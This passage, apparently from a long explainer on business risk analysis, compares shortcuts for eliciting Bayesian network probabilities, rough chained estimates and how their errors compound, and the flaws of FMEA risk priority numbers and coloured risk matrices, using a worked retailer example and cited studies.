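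This method assumes that every cause pushes the result steadily in one direction. With a weighted average, good training also always makes up for some of a bad layout. If a bad enough layout ruins accuracy regardless of training, the analyst has to combine the causes another way, such as by giving more weight to the worst one. The weights and the spread are also hard to judge, and Blomaard and colleagues point out that experts are expected to find them by trial and error.

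### Tests of the shortcuts

Blomaard and colleagues compared ranked nodes with two newer methods. They used three networks whose tables experts had filled in completely, on bees in Britain, household food security in Australia and the survival of polar bears. With InterBeta, one of the newer methods, experts fill in only two rows of the table, one with every cause at its best and one with every cause at its worst. A computer fits a curve to each row and interpolates the rows between.

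On the largest table, InterBeta came closer to the experts' figures than ranked nodes did, and it needed fewer inputs. Adding a weight for each cause cut the remaining error by nearly 30% and still needed 96% fewer entries than the full table. However, a program chose each method's inputs by searching for those that best reproduced the finished table, and experts working without that table would probably do worse. The comparison also shows only how well each method reproduces expert opinion, because nobody had observed the true probabilities.

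Drury and colleagues had a firmer benchmark, a medical network based on 205,087 health records. They took one node, whether a person has anxiety, which has four causes and needs 24 probabilities. They then simplified it in five ways, again letting a program find the best inputs. Dividing their total error by the 24 rows gives the average distance from the true probability:

| Method | How it simplifies the table | Probabilities needed | Average error, percentage points |
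|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Drops the least influential cause | 12 | 2.7 |
| Divorcing | Merges two causes into one yes/no node | 8 | 2.1 |
| Simple canonical model | Merges all the causes into one yes/no node | 2 | 5.3 |
| Independent causal influences | Gives each cause its own separate mechanism, as in noisy-OR | 9 | 2.3 |
| Surjective version of the same | Lets causes that interact share a mechanism | 14 | 1.5 |

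Divorcing looks like the best trade-off here, since it needs a third as many probabilities and has an error of about two percentage points. But many of the true probabilities are low, and a two-point error matters much more at 3% than at 50%. The comparison also covers only one node in one medical network. Drury and colleagues advise choosing a method separately for each node, and they are building a fully elicited network to test the shortcuts on.

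Other researchers make each question easier instead of asking fewer. De Persis, Bosque and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks*, worked with engineers who had little time to judge the risk that a spacecraft explodes as it re-enters the atmosphere. They started from a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes through AND and OR gates, and treated it as a Bayesian network. The expert picks the cause they are most confident about and gives a range for its probability, say 1% to 5%. They then rate each other cause as moderately, strongly or very strongly more or less likely than that one, and a formula turns the ratings into probability ranges.

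In a made-up example with four causes, comparing every pair of causes gave an average probability of 8.8% for the unwanted event. Comparing each cause only with one chosen cause gave 9.7%, so making fewer comparisons changed the result little. The weak point is converting words to numbers. De Persis and colleagues set their scale using a simple example with two events, and an engineer who says "strongly more likely" may not mean what the scale assumes.

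Language models can also supply the probabilities. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on eighty published networks. The models filled in the tables from each network's diagram, and their answers were closer to the published figures than random or equal probabilities were.

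The models' estimates were most useful as a starting point to combine with data. The method treats a model's estimate as if it came from α past observations, then adds the real ones. If a model's estimate of the chance of a late delivery is 0.2, α is 10, and the retailer then sees 3 late deliveries out of 10, the combined estimate is (10 × 0.2 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 0.25. Nafar and colleagues found that this worked better than starting from equal probabilities, especially when data were scarce. The same formula works for a human expert's estimate. The test may overstate the models' accuracy, since they could have seen some of the published networks in training. The published tables may also contain guesses.

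### Turning a worksheet into a network

An FMEA worksheet already contains much of what a network needs. The entries in the cause, failure mode and effect columns become nodes, with arrows from cause to failure mode to effect. A cause that appears in several rows becomes a single node. In the retailer's worksheet, a fault at the payment provider could explain both the payment outage and the double charge, so the network has one node for the fault, with arrows to both.

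Existing controls become nodes or table entries. The packing check catches half of all picking mistakes, so the probability that a wrong item ships, given a picking mistake, is 0.5. Severity becomes a cost attached to the effect.

The occurrence scores are harder to convert. A score of 7 on the retailer's scale means 3 to 12 times a year, so the team should take the actual figure of 4 from the outage log. If a node has two causes, someone also has to estimate what happens when both are present, which the FMEA did not require.

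Published conversions don't always follow this route. Carpitella, Izquierdo and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Industrial Risk Analysis via a Human Factor-Driven Bayesian Network Approach*, worked with four food companies that produce salt, olive oil and wine. Sixty managers, directors and workers scored ten supply chain risks (such as damaged goods, inefficient delivery and problems with suppliers) from 1 to 5 on severity, occurrence and a "human factor", the likelihood of human error, which replaced detection. A weighted geometric mean, rounded down, combined the three into one score per risk.

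The researchers then gave the scores to a program that looks for statistical dependence between variables and draws the arrows itself. The nodes were the ten risk scores and each person's job, so an arrow between two risks means that people's scores for the two were related, not that one event makes the other more likely. For example, the program linked job to the scores for commercial problems and poor strategy, which managers typically rated higher than workers did.

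The output was a diagram, a list of link strengths and the distribution of scores for a given job. Carpitella and colleagues concluded that companies should tackle safety and transport first because those two risks had the most links. That doesn't follow from the data. Even if people who worry about transport also worry about deliveries, better transport won't necessarily make deliveries more reliable. The study did not compare the network with any record of actual delays, damage or accidents.

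An earlier version, *Integrating the human factor in FMECA-based risk evaluation through Bayesian networks* (Carpitella, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2020), used twenty people at one company. In the sample scores from the company's safety officer, seven of the ten risks tied at 2, which leaves little for a program to learn from. The resulting network had two main groups of risks, whereas the 2025 network joined all ten. The companies, the people and the program's search method all differed between the two versions, so either network may depend heavily on those choices.

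Both papers criticise traditional FMEA for ignoring failures that happen at the same time, but the later one adds that its own method doesn't evaluate them either. The port example needs probabilities of events to evaluate them, and a network of scores doesn't contain any.

### Supply, product and project risk

Bayesian networks for business that start from events are more useful, but most of the published evidence for them consists of demonstrations. For example, Käki and colleagues modelled a company with two suppliers. Each of the three firms has a 5% chance of a disruption of its own, and a disrupted supplier has a 50% chance of disrupting the company. The company's total risk of disruption is 9.7%.

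They then calculated how the company's risk would change if each supplier became perfectly reliable or was certain to fail. For one supplier, the risk would fall to 7.4% in the first case and rise to 54% in the second. The first figure helps a buyer decide whose reliability to improve, and the second shows where a backup matters. An FMEA could not provide either figure, because its scores don't capture how one firm's failure changes another's chance of failing. But the probabilities in this example are assumptions, and the larger networks in the study are randomly generated by computer. The study shows that the calculation works and gives sensible rankings, but not whether real companies could estimate the inputs well enough.

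*Combining evidence in risk analysis using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton and Neil, 2004) describes a network for buying safety-critical components. Before any evidence is entered, the network gives a component a 48% chance of running for ten years without a safety failure. The figure is 70% for a component of medium complexity and heavy use from a very good supplier. If the best possible testing then finds no faults, the figure rises above the 95% target. If the testing turns out to have been very poor, the figure falls back to about 70%, because bad testers find no faults in bad components either.

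That last step is a good argument for networks, because an FMEA team could easily give credit for a clean test report without asking who ran the test. The numbers are weaker evidence, since the example is a simplified version of a real model and the paper doesn't report how components later performed. Fenton and Neil also run Agena, a company that sells network software, and they give no figures for the acclaimed results they report at Philips and other firms.

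Fenton and Neil point to a study in which a statistical model fitted to past software projects could not predict that a team that does no testing will find no defects, because the data contained no such projects. A Bayesian network gets this right because the person who builds it already knows this and can include it. Being able to add knowledge missing from the data is useful for new products and rare events, but the example doesn't show that a network predicts defects accurately in ordinary projects.

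Coelho's four networks at Unbabel cover whether the company can build a product, whether users can figure out how to use it, whether they will want it and whether it will make money. For each network, one expert supplied the structure and probabilities in two to five one-hour interviews. In the network on whether customers will want a product, the risk of failure starts at 70% when nothing is known about the causes. It falls to 56% if the company finds it easy to recruit early customers who will recommend the product. Easy recruitment is an easily checked sign of demand rather than a cause of it, so the network lowers the risk by inferring cause from effect.

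Coelho checked the networks by setting some nodes to extreme states and asking whether the results matched the experts' beliefs. They mostly did, as expected, since the same experts had supplied the probabilities. The check can catch a slip in a table or a misplaced arrow, but it can't show that an expert is too optimistic, and Coelho acknowledges that the interviews were open to several known biases. One comparison used a figure from outside the interviews. The expert's 68% chance that a product is feasible is close to the 70% completion rate that industry advisers recommend. But that rate is a target, and the company's own record of finished projects would have been a better test.

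Banks have also tried networks on losses from fraud and failed processes, where rare large losses are the hardest to estimate. As with the port, the forecasts that a network adds are the slowest to check. The retailer could compare the 14% rate of late deliveries with its records within a few years. But over five years of monthly shipments, the shared-port network predicts about three months in which both suppliers are late, while assuming the suppliers are independent gives about one, so a count of two would not show which was right. The retailer would learn more by recording each month whether the port was open, because that tests the arrows in the diagram directly.

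## What shortcuts do practitioners use, and how do rough guesses compound?

A team with one free afternoon can't fill in a full FMEA worksheet or a Bayesian network's probability tables. Instead, it usually does a one-meeting FMEA, draws an arrow diagram with one probability per box, multiplies a chain of guesses together, or estimates in round steps such as 1, 3, 10 and 30.

### An FMEA in one meeting

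Product on Purpose's *FMEA-lite*, an entry in an online catalogue of thinking methods, describes a version of FMEA short enough for a meeting. The team skips the formal sheets, lists the ways a plan could fail, roughly rates each for severity, occurrence and detection, and starts with the worst.

The short version keeps the list of failures and the question of whether anyone would notice them in time, which ordinary risk lists leave out. It drops the written causes, effects and controls, so a new manager who reads "detection: 4" six months later can't tell which control the team had in mind. According to the catalogue, the short version hardly differs from a premortem, a meeting in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and works out why. The catalogue recommends adding a detection column to a premortem instead.

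Short versions often use scores from 1 to 5, as Carpitella and colleagues did with their food companies. *What are the chances* (Kendrick, 2012), a paper for project managers, suggests a five-level probability scale with breakpoints at 4%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Kendrick prefers uneven steps because people struggle to choose between the middle levels of an even scale, and ties the steps to familiar odds such as a coin toss or a throw of a die.

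The coarseness of the scale matters most at its lowest level, which covers every probability under 4% a year, including the retailer's fire at 1 in 200. For a €6 million loss, that level spans expected losses from almost nothing to €240,000 a year.

Kendrick also suggests a quick way to check a guess by turning it into a bet. Someone who thinks a delivery has a 10% chance of being late should be willing to take a bet that pays $100 if it is on time and loses $900 if it is late. People who hesitate probably think the risk is higher than they said.

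### Arrows with one probability each

The Uncertainty Project's *Bayesian Thinking and Product Risks*, a newsletter for company leaders, sketches a network for a new product. Engineers are 80% confident that they can build it. Designers are 60% confident that people will be able to use it if it is built. Marketing staff are 60% confident that customers will value it, and business leaders are 90% confident that it will meet its goals if customers buy it and keep using it. Coelho's networks covered the same four questions but included a table for each.

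The sketch keeps the diagram and the habit of revising a probability when new evidence arrives, but it drops most of each table, including the rows for what happens when a cause is absent. It also doesn't show how the marketing figure relates to the first two, so the four numbers don't determine the product's chance of success. If success needs all four, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 26% when the marketing figure is independent of the others, as high as 43% when the versions people can use are also the ones they value, and as low as 7% when they are mostly different versions.

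The newsletter advises readers to "skip the math for now", but its own example of updating shows the danger of doing so. A manager believes that an action will bring about a result. The manager estimates a 40% chance of the result, a 70% chance that the action goes ahead, and a 60% chance that the action took place if the result happens. By Bayes' theorem, once the action has gone ahead, the chance of the result falls to 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 34%. The newsletter attributes this drop to statistics being counter-intuitive.

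The reason is that the guesses contradict the manager's belief that the action helps. They imply a 34% chance of the result with the action and 53% without it, so the action does harm. If the manager had filled in a probability table, they would have entered those two figures directly and seen the mistake. In a second version, the action has a 50% chance of going ahead, and the newsletter gives an updated figure of 75%, when the correct figure is 48%.

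### A chain of guesses

*Risk Forecasting with Bayes Rule* (Howard, 2022), a column for security executives, estimated the chance that a US organisation suffers a serious cyber incident in a given year. The FBI's complaint centre received 847,376 complaints in 2021 and estimated that 15% of victims report, which implies about 5.6 million incidents. Howard counted every reported incident as serious and guessed that a quarter of the unreported ones were too. That makes just over 2 million serious incidents, and dividing by 6.3 million companies, schools and public bodies gives 32%.

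A chain like this shows each step, and Howard lists the assumptions so that readers can challenge them. But the chain leaves out the ranges, the causes and any differences between organisations, so a small concrete firm gets the same 32% as a multinational.

Howard then compared the answer with figures that the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, had drawn from breach records. For companies with revenue under $1 billion, the yearly chance was below 2%, less than a sixteenth of Howard's estimate. Changing the guess of a quarter doesn't close the gap, because the chain would give 13% even if none of the unreported incidents were serious. Much of the excess probably comes from treating every complaint as a serious incident at an organisation, since private individuals also complain to the FBI. Cyentia's figure may be too low, because its researchers found that large firms are over 1,000 times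 more likely than small ones to report a breach.

For a film company with revenue of $116 million, Howard considered which figure would be worth a $100 bet and settled on 17%. That is halfway between the first guess of 32% and 2% in percentage points. In ratios, it is much closer to 32%, and the midpoint would be 8%.

### Half-orders of magnitude

The numbers 1, 3, 10 and 30 are half an order of magnitude apart, meaning each is about √10, or 3.2, times the one before. In *Optimal Choice of Granularity In Commonsense Estimation*, Hobbs and Kreinovich (2001) observe that people are comfortable judging whether a crowd had 100, 300 or 1,000 people, and less comfortable with finer or coarser choices. In both of their mathematical models of rough estimation, the best next figure was three to four times the last.

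*Business Continuity Examples of Order-of-Magnitude Thinking* (2015), a blog post, applies these steps to a hypothetical software company with 300 staff near San Francisco. Each threat gets a low and a high figure for frequency and for cost. The last two columns multiply the two low figures and the two high ones:

| Threat | How often | Cost each time | Low, per year | High, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
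| Blizzard | once in 30 to 100 years | $30,000 to $300,000 | $300 | $10,000 |
| Earthquake | once in 10 to 100 years | $200,000 to $4 million | $2,000 | $400,000 |
| Aviation accident | once in 100,000 to 10 million years | $200,000 to $4 million | 2 cents | $40 |
| Pandemic | once in 3 to 30 years | $180,000 to $1.6 million | $6,000 | $530,000 |

This shortcut discards the least of the four. Its figures are frequencies and amounts of money, so they can legitimately be multiplied, and its ranges show how uncertain the analyst is. However, it omits causes, controls and links between threats. The post also leaves out lost revenue, penalties and bankruptcy, which could raise the earthquake's cost far above $4 million.

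Rounding a figure to the nearest half-order of magnitude adds a further error of up to a factor of 1.8, so the product of two rounded figures can be off by a factor of up to 3.2. The retailer's four outages a year at €5,000 each become three at €3,000, which cuts the expected annual loss from €20,000 to €9,000.

### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose the retailer wants a figure for the theft of customer data, which it has never experienced. Its team makes five guesses. Staff receive 300 fraudulent emails a year and fall for 3% of them, and 1% of those they fall for give a thief access to the customer database. Each theft exposes 30,000 customers, at a cost of €10 each. Multiplying the five guesses gives €27,000 a year, close to the €30,000 for the fire.

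The team is 90% sure that each guess is within a factor of 3 of the truth, in either direction. Suppose also that the errors are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a guess is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the spread of the sum is √5 times the spread of one guess, and the 90% range for the product is a factor of

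3^√5 ≈ 12

in either direction. The expected loss then lies somewhere between €2,300 and €315,000 a year.

Johnston, Rickett and Jones (2014), in *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning*, give the same square-root rule for back-of-the-envelope calculations in biology. Braband and Schäbe (2015), in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition*, use similar reasoning to ask how precise the inputs to a safety analysis must be. They conclude that inputs in steps of √10 can give a result accurate to one order of magnitude, but only over two or three additions or multiplications, fewer than the four multiplications in the retailer's chain.

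Independent errors partly cancel. Errors that share a cause don't, and a nervous security manager may well guess high on all five questions. If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always move together, the factor is 3 to the power √(5 × (1 + 4r)):

| Correlation between errors | Factor either way | 90% range for the yearly loss |
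|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | €2,300 to €315,000 |
| 0.3 | 38 | €700 to €1 million |
| 0.5 | 70 | €400 to €1.9 million |
| 1 | 243 | €110 to €6.6 million |

In the last row, all five guesses are wrong by a factor of 3 in the same direction, which compounds to 3⁵ = 243. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 triples the factor. Optimism can produce errors in the same direction, and Kendrick thinks project teams tend to underestimate the chance of unwelcome events.

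Asking more people doesn't remove an error they all share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 language models made order-of-magnitude estimates. All of them tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and each one's average error was upward. Pooling the 15 would have cut the bias almost fourfold if their biases had been independent, but because the biases ran the same way, pooling didn't reduce it. Colleagues who have read the same news story about a data theft could also share an error.

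### Why a chain of best guesses comes out too low

The retailer's €27,000 is a median, so the true figure is equally likely to be above or below it. The expected value is higher because an estimate that is too low by some factor misses by more euros than one that is too high by the same factor. If the estimate is three times too low, the true figure is €81,000, or €54,000 more, but if it is three times too high, the true figure is €9,000, or only €18,000 less.

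The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If a guess has a 90% range from one third of its median to three times its median, then σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.67, and its mean is 1.25 times its median. The product of five such independent guesses has σ = 0.67 × √5 = 1.49, so its mean is e^1.115, or about 3, times its median.

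The expected loss from data theft is therefore about €82,000 a year, nearly three times the figure for the fire. Allowing for uncertainty about the fire would raise its figure too, but only to about €37,500 if its yearly chance is uncertain by a factor of 3 and its cost is known. The data theft ranks first by expected loss, although the fire ranks first by middle guesses.

The gap is even wider if people give the value they think most likely, because the most likely value of a lognormal distribution is below its median. The product of five such values is about 1/28 of the expected value.

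The correction depends heavily on the highest values, and some of them may be impossible. If the retailer has only 40,000 customers, a theft can't expose 90,000. The team can handle such limits by giving each guess a range. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, repeats this thousands of times and averages the results. Johnston and colleagues built a free web calculator that does this. It also narrows each input's range by 10% in turn to show which one adds most to the uncertainty.

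### The case for rough estimates

Rough estimates can still be good enough despite these errors, because many decisions depend on differences much larger than the errors. In the business continuity example, the middle figure is about 90 cents a year for the aviation accident and about $28,000 for the earthquake. The aviation figure would have to be too low by a factor of more than 30,000 to change their order.

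The blizzard is a harder case because its highest figure, $10,000, is above the earthquake's lowest. But multiplying one high estimate by another exaggerates the overlap, as the blog post acknowledges. If the stated ranges are 90% ranges with independent lognormal errors, the 90% range for annual cost is $500 to $6,400 for the blizzard and $4,300 to $187,000 for the earthquake. The earthquake then has about a 98% chance of being the larger risk. An analyst's few paragraphs of reasoning therefore provide good evidence for planning for earthquakes first.

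Rough steps also make disagreement easier to see. In a blog post favouring such estimates, Patel suggests that people choose between £1,000, £10,000 and £100,000 a month and refuse to discuss £47,000. Two managers who say £47,000 and £52,000 have nothing to argue about, but if one says £10,000 and the other £100,000, they probably have different events in mind. If a team discusses only the total, it may never find out which step its members disagree on.

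Splitting an estimate also shows which parts somebody can look up, and looking them up is a better use of time than arguing about the total. The retailer's mail filter counts fraudulent emails and its database counts customers. With those two figures known, only three guesses remain, and the factor falls from 12 to 3^√3, or about 7.

None of this helps much when two risks are close together. The fire's €30,000 falls well within the range for data theft, €2,300 to €315,000, so the retailer can't rank the two from these guesses alone.

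### Tests of breaking a question into parts

The case for chains also assumes that people estimate the parts better than the whole. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested this with 151 students in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. Half estimated quantities such as US tobacco production directly, and half estimated the parts, such as the share of people who smoked and how many cigarettes they smoked a day. Estimates built from parts were significantly more accurate in 9 of 13 comparisons and worse in one. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those built from parts.

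A larger experiment found a limit to this advantage. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave ten problems to 280 people. The error figures below are typical ratios between the estimate and the truth, so 1 is perfect:

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
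| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting an estimate into parts improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or above, though only three of those gains were clearly more than chance. It reduced accuracy for three of the four smaller quantities. When people estimated the number of Argentine immigrants, they were as unsure of each part as of the total, and their errors weren't independent, so combining the parts made a fair guess much worse. MacGregor and Armstrong advise checking how widely people's answers vary for the whole and for the parts, and using the direct estimate if it varies less.

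By that test, the retailer should guess its yearly outages directly and split its estimate of data theft into parts. But the evidence for splitting comes from estimates of very large numbers, and a rare business risk has a very small probability. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people might have the same trouble with very small numbers, but didn't test any.

Other experiments have found no benefit from splitting an estimate into parts. In *Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), people gave whole probability ranges, and splitting made neither their middle estimates nor their ranges more accurate, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. Splitting also turned a tendency to underestimate into a tendency to overestimate. A chain can therefore come out too high even though multiplying medians pushes the expected loss down, so multiplying every chain by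 3 is not a sound routine correction.

Splitting an estimate into parts worked better when the parts combined into an average. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by judging how likely the answer was if a related event was true and how likely it was if the event was false. The conditional judgements gave more accurate and more consistent results. The final probability is their weighted average, P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A), so errors shrink instead of growing as they would in a long product. If the two judgements have equal weight and independent errors of typically 10 percentage points, their average is typically off by about 7. A Bayesian network does the same calculation when it adds up the port-open and port-closed rows.

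Forecasts by AI models suggest that the gain from splitting a question into parts may come from the information that splitting brings in. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) prompted four models from 2024 to break 100 questions into parts or to make rough chain estimates, and found no significant change in accuracy. The models had to answer from memory, so splitting the questions brought in no outside information. Prompting them to reason in Bayesian steps made their forecasts worse.

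In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents split each of 500 questions about real events into three to five sub-questions, then research and forecast each one before making the final forecast. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, improved from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better). The agents did extra research for every sub-question and did it two days later, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of splitting the question from the benefit of knowing more. For a team estimating at a whiteboard, the result suggests that time is better spent researching one of the numbers in the chain than adding another guess to it.

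## What goes wrong when risk scores are multiplied or placed in a coloured grid?

In the retailer's FMEA worksheet, multiplying the scores ranks payment outages (RPN 56) above the warehouse fire (RPN 50), although the fire has the higher expected loss.

Some teams leave out detection and multiply only severity by occurrence. The outages then score 28, the wrong items 18 and the fire 10. The outages, which have the lowest expected loss, now rank first, and the fire, the only risk that could bankrupt the retailer, ranks last.

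### Gaps, ties and uneven steps

Three scores from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but their products take only 120 different values. As Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) point out in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, 88% of the numbers up to 1,000 never occur. The highest possible products are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. Most are much smaller, and about half of the combinations come to 100 or less. An RPN of 360 is higher than 862 of the 1,000 combinations, though it sounds modest on a scale that ends at 1,000.

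Very different failures can share an RPN. The values 60, 72 and 120 each come from 24 combinations of scores, and 360 comes from 15. Wheeler looked up what these 15 mean in the car industry's manual. One is a safety hazard that strikes without warning, affects about one vehicle in three, and has a moderately high chance of being detected before production (10 × 9 × 4). Another is a flaw in fit and finish that also affects one vehicle in three and that nobody can detect at the design stage (4 × 9 × 10). A team that sorts its worksheet by RPN would treat the two as equally urgent.

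The effect of one extra point also depends on the other scores. With severity written first, 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both make 192, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first and only 24 to the second. On the car industry's scale, the step from 3 to 4 is between two minor annoyances, while the step from 8 to 9 is roughly the step from an unhappy customer to a possible injury.

In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), Bowles objected to the same gaps, ties and uneven steps, and to treating ordinal scores as quantities, but granted that the method is well documented and easy to apply. Gaps do little harm by themselves, and a team can break a tie by looking at the severity column. Reversed rankings are harder to spot because nothing in the worksheet shows them.

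### Why multiplying favours the middle of the scale

Suppose each step on a severity scale means ten times the cost, and each step on an occurrence scale means ten times the frequency. Then the cost is proportional to 10^S and the frequency to 10^O, so the expected loss is proportional to

10^S × 10^O = 10^(S + O)

The team should therefore add the scores. A failure with a severity of 2 and an occurrence of 9 totals 11, and one with 5 for both totals 10, so the first has ten times the expected loss. Multiplying gives 18 and 25, which ranks the smaller risk higher.

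Multiplication overstates middling risks and understates both rare disasters and frequent nuisances, because among pairs of scores with the same sum, the product is largest when the scores are closest together. For example, 5 × 6 is 30 and 1 × 10 is 10, though both pairs add up to 11. The retailer's fire is an extreme case, with a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 1.

The steps on the retailer's scales are not all factors of ten, but adding the scores still works well. The eight pairs from (2, 9) to (9, 2) all add up to 11, and their expected losses, using the geometric midpoint of each range, lie between about €19,000 and €63,000 a year. The products for the same pairs run from 18 to 30, and the pair with the highest expected loss does not have the highest product. The scores for the outages, the fire and the wrong items also add up to 11 each, and their expected losses are similar at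 €20,000, €30,000 and €30,000.

The 2018 edition of the international standard for FMEA offers the sum S + O + D as an alternative to multiplying the scores when scales are logarithmic, so that each step multiplies the quantity by a constant factor. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in cars, adds scores for severity, exposure and controllability. A total of 6 or less falls in the lowest class, while totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 lead to four levels of increasingly strict requirements (Krisper, 2021, *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*).

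Adding scores produces more ties than multiplying them. Three scores from 1 to 10 give only 28 different sums, and as many as 75 combinations share the same sum. Ciani and colleagues consider this the method's main weakness. On a logarithmic scale, though, a tie means two risks are about the same size, and a team that needs a finer distinction should go back to the frequencies and costs.

The detection score causes problems in either formula. Krisper asks whether a hazard is any less severe because somebody can detect it. A check does reduce a risk if it stops the failure from reaching a customer, but the team should count that benefit only once. The retailer's 2,000 wrong items a year are the ones the packing check missed, and the €5,000 cost of an outage already reflects how quickly the alarm brings staff to fix it. Including the detection score counts both controls a second time.

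### What Cox proved about risk matrices

A team using a risk matrix places each risk in a cell according to its likelihood and impact, and the cell's colour, usually green, yellow or red, sets the priority. This avoids multiplication, but whoever coloured the grid still had to decide which combinations are worse, so the matrix has the same problems as multiplying scores.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines when a matrix's colours agree with a ranking by probability times impact. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military safety standard. One fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the most frequent category. The matrix rates the small leak medium, because an ounce counts as negligible damage, and the large spill high. But the small leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week,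 more than five times as much as the large spill. The top frequency category has no upper limit, so it can include both one leak a week and 840.

Cox proved that careful colouring can't remove such errors entirely. The proof sets three conditions, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains in detail:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
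- A risk that grows steadily can't jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Risks of equal size get the same colour, at least where red and green are concerned.

The proof then uses the shape of the cells. On a grid of probability against impact, points of equal risk form a curve that slopes downwards, while the edges of the cells are vertical or horizontal. If a red cell and a green cell share an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge passes through both. Some points in the green cell then lie above the curve and some in the red cell lie below it. This breaks the first condition, so a red cell and a green cell can never share an edge.

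Red can't appear in the bottom row or the left column either, because the cells there extend to a probability or an impact of zero and so contain risks smaller than some in the green corner. Together, the three conditions allow only one colouring of a three-by-three grid with three colours. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow. A four-by-four grid also has only one possible colouring.

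Even with this best colouring, the colours guarantee the right order only when one risk is red and the other green. If probabilities and impacts are spread evenly and independently, this is true of only about 12% of pairs in the three-by-three grid and 22% in the four-by-four grid. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of pairs.

The proof's assumptions don't fit every company. The colouring result assumes equal steps from 0 to 1 on both axes and a risk that could fall anywhere in the grid. It also treats probability and impact as single numbers. A reader of the blog Eight to Late who worked on manned spaceflight objected that both are distributions, and that the programme instead defines each level in specific engineering terms. The blog's author agreed, but replied that the theorem still applies to the many teams that define risk as one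 number times another.

That definition matters most for rare disasters. With equal steps, the retailer's fire, at 1 in 200, falls in the bottom row and must be green, the same colour as a 1-in-200 chance of losing a roll of tape. Most managers would object, with good reason, because a firm that could not survive the fire should treat it as worse than its expected loss suggests, as Bernoulli's merchant did with his cargo. A company that colours the fire red breaks Cox's rules because it is using a different measure of risk.

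Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that Kaplan and Garrick's three questions about risk need a fourth, about how the decision maker feels about each outcome. Wall simulated the cost of earthquakes over twenty years and applied a formula that weighs losses more heavily than gains. Under this formula, a manager who regards a cost of 20 units as normal should see a significant risk, while one whose normal cost is above 27.8 should see none, even though the simulated costs are the same. The colours in a matrix depend on the same kind of judgement, so a head office that issues one grid to all its subsidiaries makes that judgement for all of them.

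### When the colours are worse than guessing

Cox's best-known result concerns risks for which severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain it with a grid of two by two. Low frequency with low severity is a low risk, high with high is a high risk, and the two mixed cells are medium. Suppose every risk lies on the line

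frequency = z − severity

so that more severe events are less frequent. Take z as 0.75 and put the border between low and high at 0.5 on both axes. A risk with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so it counts as low, and its size is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05, so it counts as medium, but its size is only 0.035.

All along the line, every risk in the low cell is at least 0.125 and every risk in the medium cells is at most 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks any two risks with different colours the wrong way round, so choosing between them at random would be more accurate.

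This pattern is common in business because companies work hardest to prevent their worst accidents, so the severe ones that remain tend to be rare. The retailer's three risks follow it exactly, with the costliest event the least frequent. A perfect straight line is an extreme case, so Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether the problem appears in real data. They ranked 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood by how common each was in Canada between 1987 and 1996, and by severity, which they judged on a scale from 10 to 100,000. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.81.

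In the real data, the matrix never rated a higher-risk infection below a lower-risk one. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while the largest risk in the low category was 3. The low category did cover a thousandfold range, from 0.003 to 3, which Cox calls range compression. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the general trend. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, below the 3 of a real infection rated low.

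Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that the fault is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. Their test covers only 12 infections, and its severity figures are judgements in powers of ten. The test also used logarithmic categories, whereas the worst case above uses equal steps. On logarithmic axes, lines of equal risk are straight diagonals, so colours that follow the diagonals work about as well as adding scores. But if a cell spans a factor of ten in both likelihood and impact, it still covers a hundredfold range of risk.

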